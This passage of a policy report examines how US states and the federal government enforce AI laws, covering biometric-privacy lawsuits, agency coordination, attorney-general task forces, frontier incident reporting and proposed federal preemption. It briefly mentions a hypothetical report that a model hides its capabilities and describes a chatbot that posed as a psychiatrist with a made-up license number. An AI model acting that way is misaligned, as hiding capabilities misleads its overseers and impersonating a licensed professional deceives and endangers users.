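A portal also needs someone who understands the reports. A report that "the model is hiding what it can do" could describe a serious discovery or a misunderstanding of an ordinary test result, and only a technologist would know what to ask next. Even a well-staffed portal will mostly receive reports about companies whose employees are unhappy, since someone with millions of dollars in company stock may prefer to say nothing.

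### Private lawsuits

Legislators can also give injured people a private right of action, meaning the right to sue. The best-known example in technology law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires a company to give written notice and get written consent before it collects someone's fingerprint or face scan. Victims can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted intentionally, plus legal fees. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a boy's thumbprint at a Six Flags amusement park, that people can sue over a violation without proving any further harm.

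Lawyers made little use of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act until about 2015, but they have since filed well over a thousand cases. The largest settlement was the $650 million that Facebook paid over its face-tagging feature. About 1.6 million people filed claims and the lawyers received $97.5 million, which left roughly $345 for each claimant. No state agency had to investigate or hire an engineer. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce, and he did not sue under it until 2022.

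The law is easy to enforce because violations are easy to prove. A worker knows that she scans her finger every morning, and her employer either has her signed consent or doesn't, so her lawyer doesn't need to explain how the scanner works.

The same simplicity made the law expensive for companies that posed little danger. Many defendants were ordinary employers that had bought fingerprint time clocks. In 2022 a jury found that BNSF Railway had violated the act 45,600 times by scanning truck drivers' fingerprints, which came to $228 million in damages at $5,000 per violation. The case later settled for $75 million. In 2023 the state's supreme court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its roughly 9,500 workers more than $17 billion.

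The following year, legislators limited each person to one recovery for the collection of her data, however many times a company scanned her. Under that rule, White Castle would owe at most about $47.5 million for collecting the scans. Consumers have been affected too. Sony does not sell Aibo, its robot dog, in Illinois because the dog recognizes faces.

Private lawsuits would work less well for most AI laws. As in New York City, a rejected job applicant may not know that software scored her. If she does sue, her lawyer must hire the kind of statistician the state lacks, and few lawyers will pay for one unless the case covers thousands of applicants or the law provides fixed damages. A disclosure rule suits private enforcement better, because an applicant can prove that she never got a notice. But paying everyone who did not get a notice could bankrupt a small employer even if its software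 was fair, so a legislature copying Illinois would do well to include the one-recovery limit from the start.

Private lawsuits over frontier AI mostly come too late, because victims can't sue until after a catastrophe, and the company that caused it might not have enough money to pay them. California and New York leave enforcement of developers' safety duties to their attorneys general. Under SB 53, though, an employee can sue a developer that retaliates against her for reporting a danger, and her lawsuit may give the court internal documents that no state official has requested.

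## Coordination between agencies, states and the federal government

One AI product can fall under several offices in the same state, and the office with the power to act often lacks the technical staff. The same mismatch exists between states, and between the states and the federal government. Sharing staff and evidence costs less than hiring, but the offices have to agree to it and the law has to allow it.

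### Who does what in California

| Office | Its part of AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Consumer protection, privacy and frontier AI laws | A large office with few technology staff |
| CalPrivacy | Privacy act, including rules on automated decisions from January 2027 | Discrimination is another agency's job |
| Civil Rights Department | Discrimination by hiring software, under rules in force since October 2025 | Relies heavily on complaints |
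| Insurance and managed care departments | Health insurers' use of AI to decide whether care is necessary | Insurers only |
| Cal OES | Reports from frontier developers | Cannot sue |
| Government Operations Agency | Private assessors and auditors | Need not receive their findings on a model |
| Department of Technology | The state's own software | No power over private companies' products |

If a 58-year-old in Oakland suspects that software rejected her job application because of her age, California's Civil Rights Department can demand the employer's records, which employers must keep for four years under its rules. From January, CalPrivacy can ask whether the employer told her about the software. If the vendor advertised the tool as free of bias, the attorney general can sue over the advertisement.

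The employer might then receive three demands and describe its software differently in each answer, and nobody would notice unless the three offices compared the answers. It might settle with CalPrivacy by rewriting a notice and keep using the same score. Each office could also assume that another was handling the case. The offices would probably benefit most from sharing one of CalPrivacy's technologists, because the Civil Rights Department's case depends on someone analyzing the scores.

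New York's RAISE Act divides enforcement between the Department of Financial Services and the attorney general, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. The department receives incident reports and chooses whether to pass them to the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The attorney general's lawyers, who bring the cases, may therefore never learn of an incident if the department doesn't forward the report. The two offices could fix this with a written agreement that the department will forward every report the same day.

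Overlap can also help, because a second office may act where the first has not. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State, which licenses professionals, brought a case against the chatbot company Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, the complaint describes a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a made-up Pennsylvania license number. The department keeps the state's license records, so it could check the number without a technologist. Troutman Pepper Locke found no publicized case by an attorney general against health care AI in the first half of 2026.

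### Officers who oversee the state's own AI

Most states now have an official in charge of AI, but that official usually doesn't oversee AI companies. In November 2026, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), which represents the heads of state technology departments, published a survey of AI officers in 33 states and territories. *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that 75 percent of the officers named insufficient staffing as one of their biggest challenges and 56 percent had no dedicated AI budget. Only 44 percent could set statewide AI policy alone, another 16 percent shared that power, and just over half could enforce the policy.

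The job of state AI officer is new, and some of the shortages may ease as the offices mature. Fewer than a fifth of states had an AI officer in 2023, while at least 46 now have someone directing AI work, and 76 percent of those surveyed were the first to hold their position in its current form. NASCIO also has an interest in the survey's results, since it argues that its members' AI officers should have full authority over state agencies.

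These officers mainly govern how the state itself uses AI. They write rules for employees, review software that agencies want to buy, and keep inventories of systems in use. The survey is therefore only indirect evidence of states' capacity to regulate companies. An attorney general hires from a different budget and can compel companies to answer questions, which an AI officer rarely needs to do. But both offices recruit from the same small group of people and offer similar pay, and the AI officer's job is easier because she can refuse to buy a product if its maker won't explain it.

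The accuracy of a state's inventory of automated systems depends on what agencies report. According to CalMatters, California's Department of Technology reported in 2025 that none of nearly 200 state bodies used high-risk automated decision systems, although the prison system scores people on their risk of committing new crimes. The agencies had decided for themselves what counted as high-risk.

Thirty-one states have a privacy officer, but most of these officers lack dedicated funding, clear authority and enough staff, according to NASCIO's *Privacy Persevering* (2026). The share with any privacy staff reporting to them rose from 35 percent in 2024 to 43 percent, with a median of three people, NASCIO found. An attorney general could borrow staff from these teams, but few people are available.

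### The Consortium of Privacy Regulators

In April 2025, CalPrivacy and the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, New Jersey and Oregon announced the Consortium of Privacy Regulators. Minnesota and New Hampshire joined that October, bringing the membership to ten regulators from nine states. Texas was not among them, despite its large privacy team.

The consortium's members signed an agreement to meet regularly, share expertise and coordinate investigations. It has no laboratory or investigators of its own, and each state still pays its own staff. In its best-known joint action, a sweep announced in September 2025, CalPrivacy and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut wrote to businesses that appeared to ignore the Global Privacy Control opt-out signal.

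That violation is unusually well suited to joint work because one technologist can write a test that visits a thousand websites with the signal on, and a colleague in another state can run it the same afternoon. But each state still has to prove that the company broke that state's law, and the laws differ even among members. Indiana's privacy law does not require businesses to honor the signal, so the test would not prove a violation there.

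Evidence about AI will be harder to share. If a lender uses one model in nine states, one office could examine the model for all of them, but each state would need its own residents' loan records to show who was disadvantaged. Investigators must also protect trade secrets and documents they compelled companies to produce, so they need an agreement before they can share a company's files.

Attorneys general have pooled work this way for decades without a permanent body. A few states lead an investigation, and the rest contribute a little staff time and share in the settlement. In 2022, Oregon and Nebraska led 40 states to a $391.5 million settlement with Google over location tracking, an average of less than $10 million each. Texas sued on its own and later settled for $1.375 billion, though that settlement also covered other claims. Pooling is most useful to small states that could not have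 brought the case alone. Large states may get more money by staying out, which leaves the group without the members that have the most staff.

### The task force with OpenAI and Microsoft

In November 2025 the attorneys general of North Carolina and Utah, Democrat Jeff Jackson and Republican Derek Brown, set up an AI task force with the Attorney General Alliance, a group of attorneys general that accepts corporate sponsors. OpenAI and Microsoft joined as partners. The task force is supposed to keep attorneys general informed about new AI systems, develop basic safeguards, especially for children, and provide a standing forum for coordination, according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. Law enforcement and AI experts also take part, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

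The arrangement creates a conflict of interest because companies are helping to write safeguards that the same officials may later accuse them of ignoring. Companies have reason to propose measures they already take, and once attorneys general have endorsed those measures, a company can cite them in court as evidence that it acted reasonably. Officials who depend on a company for briefings may also hesitate to subpoena it.

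The reply is that no attorney general gave up any power by joining, and that the companies know things about their products that no state office could find out alone. Jackson says the states must act because Congress "hasn't put basic protections in place." A month later, dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies to demand protection from chatbots that encourage users' delusions. At least nine states have since sued OpenAI.

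Those lawsuits are good evidence that the task force has not protected its partners from enforcement. They are weaker evidence about whether the safeguards will be good, because a slightly lenient standard would not show up in a lawsuit. The task force could reduce the risk of setting such a standard by publishing each draft with the companies' comments and asking a researcher with no industry funding what is missing.

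### Sharing frontier safety reports

California, New York and Illinois will soon be the only states receiving incident reports from frontier developers, although an incident could harm people anywhere. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that New York pass its reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal depends on New York's AI office being in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and so already exchanges confidential files with regulators in other states.

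One such platform is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which state bank regulators use to license mortgage lenders and other financial companies. Using it would save states the cost of building their own, and officials already know how it works. Federal law also keeps information on the system confidential when regulators share it, if the officials who receive it oversee mortgages or financial services. A state banking department meets that condition, but Cal OES does not.

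Confidentiality is the main legal obstacle to sharing incident reports between states. New York's reports are exempt from its public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A copy held by another state would normally come under that state's records law, which may have no such exemption. Developers might then write as little as possible in every report. California can send its reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it is unclear whether that includes an agency in New York.

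Sharing would also be limited to what developers file. The July break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger California's reporting rule, so no office would have had a report to share. A state that received a report would still need someone to read it. The best use of the platform may be to send New York's analysis with the report, so that a banking official in Boise learns what happened and whether Idaho's hospitals or utilities should respond.

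### The president's order and the draft act

The federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws, though in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. On December 11 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which led to the Justice Department's task force for suing states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

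The order does not preempt state law by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that preemption would require further action by an agency or a court. In January, more than 20 attorneys general from both parties opposed one such action by the Federal Communications Commission. The broadband money may influence legislators in states with many rural voters sooner than any ruling, because a state can lose the money without a court decision.

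Congress can preempt state law directly. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). It would most affect the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws and their rules on how companies offer and use finished AI products.

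The line between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development is hard to draw. Suppose a state forbids chatbots from encouraging children to harm themselves. A company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, which sounds like use, or by retraining the model, which sounds like development. A court would have to decide whether the state was regulating the chatbot or the model, and both sides would need engineers to testify.

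The draft would put much of the states' approach into federal law. Developers would report incidents within 15 days, as in California, and the largest would hire a licensed outside verifier every six months. An incident could qualify even if it caused no actual harm, so the July break-in would have been more likely to qualify. State attorneys general could seek court orders, but the US attorney general would have the final say, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

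Supporters of a temporary ban tend to overlook its effect on state staffing. California has proposed ten positions for its frontier law, and New York has just opened two offices. If their frontier work stopped for three years, the staff would take other jobs, and the states would have to start hiring again when the ban ended.

### The federal center

Under the draft, incident reports would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST. The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using its preferred term for AI. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for the center from 2027 through 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

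The center had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, part of it a loan from a federal technology fund, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The institute estimates that even a minimal version of the center would cost $26 million a year. By comparison, CalPrivacy, California's privacy regulator, has $19.7 million.

The center is "tiny" and has no permanent leader, and its staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), whose summary gives no headcount. At CalPrivacy's cost of about $313,000 per position, $15 million would pay for at most 48 people, and fewer once the center paid for computing. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

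The center now seems to be publishing some research, although ABC News also reported that it had stopped. NIST lists a draft guide from the center on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities, with comments open until February 2027. The center has also examined models from the Chinese company Z.ai and run a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute, and no state office does comparable work.

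Legislators from both parties want to give the center more support. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise its funding to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the center would need.

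### One national regulator or fifty

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules cost more than one and that a small state will never have the experts to write or enforce its own. The White House adds that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The White House framework would still let states enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children.

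The argument that separate state programs waste effort is strongest for frontier AI. If every state copied California's proposed program, they would together employ 500 people and spend $140 million a year to read reports from perhaps eight companies. One well-funded national office could do that work better and could also see classified intelligence about who is trying to steal the models.

The industry's estimate of what differing state laws cost is much less reliable. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster AI adoption, not savings on compliance. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

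The draft act would also do little to reduce the differences between state laws that companies complain about most. The three frontier laws are already very similar. Privacy, hiring and chatbot laws vary far more, and states could keep most of them. Companies would have a single deadline for incident reports, but would still need legal advice for each state where they screen job applicants.

States reply that they have acted where Congress has not. In November 2025, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia, urged Congress to reject a ban on state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. The attorneys general of Texas and Florida did not join them. The group argued that broad preemption would keep states from responding quickly to new risks, and pointed to existing state laws on deepfakes, scams and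 rent-setting software.

Opponents also worry that a ban would reach further than intended. During the 2025 debate, Tech Policy Press' *Do We Need a NIST for the States* warned that the proposed definition of AI was so broad that a ban could weaken long-standing laws on child safety, privacy and fraud. The much narrower 2026 draft resolves most of that objection.

The privacy sweep and joint lawsuits give some support to the states' claim that they can pool expertise, but states have not yet examined a frontier model together. The federal claim has a similar weakness, since the center that would hold the nation's expertise has less money than CalPrivacy. Relying on one office is also risky. The center's recent troubles show that a single administration can leave it without a leader or move its senior staff, while state offices would continue to work.

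The Institute for Law & AI takes a position between the two. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wants narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction with the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. It would have barred new state obligations only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the bill as the core of the earlier draft plus an emergency power for the federal government. On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a version that would go further, replacing the ban with a federal minimum and letting states keep laws with stronger protections. She has not released the full text.

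A federal floor would give people in every state some protection, including those whose legislature has no one to draft a frontier law. Companies would still face more than one set of rules, and judges would have to decide which law is more protective. New York requires a short report within 72 hours, while the June draft would have allowed 15 days. New York's deadline looks stricter, but a company could argue that a fuller, later report protects the public better.

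The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). A broad federal ban on state AI laws is therefore unlikely to pass soon. A federal minimum standard that states could exceed has better prospects, though the president would still have to sign it.
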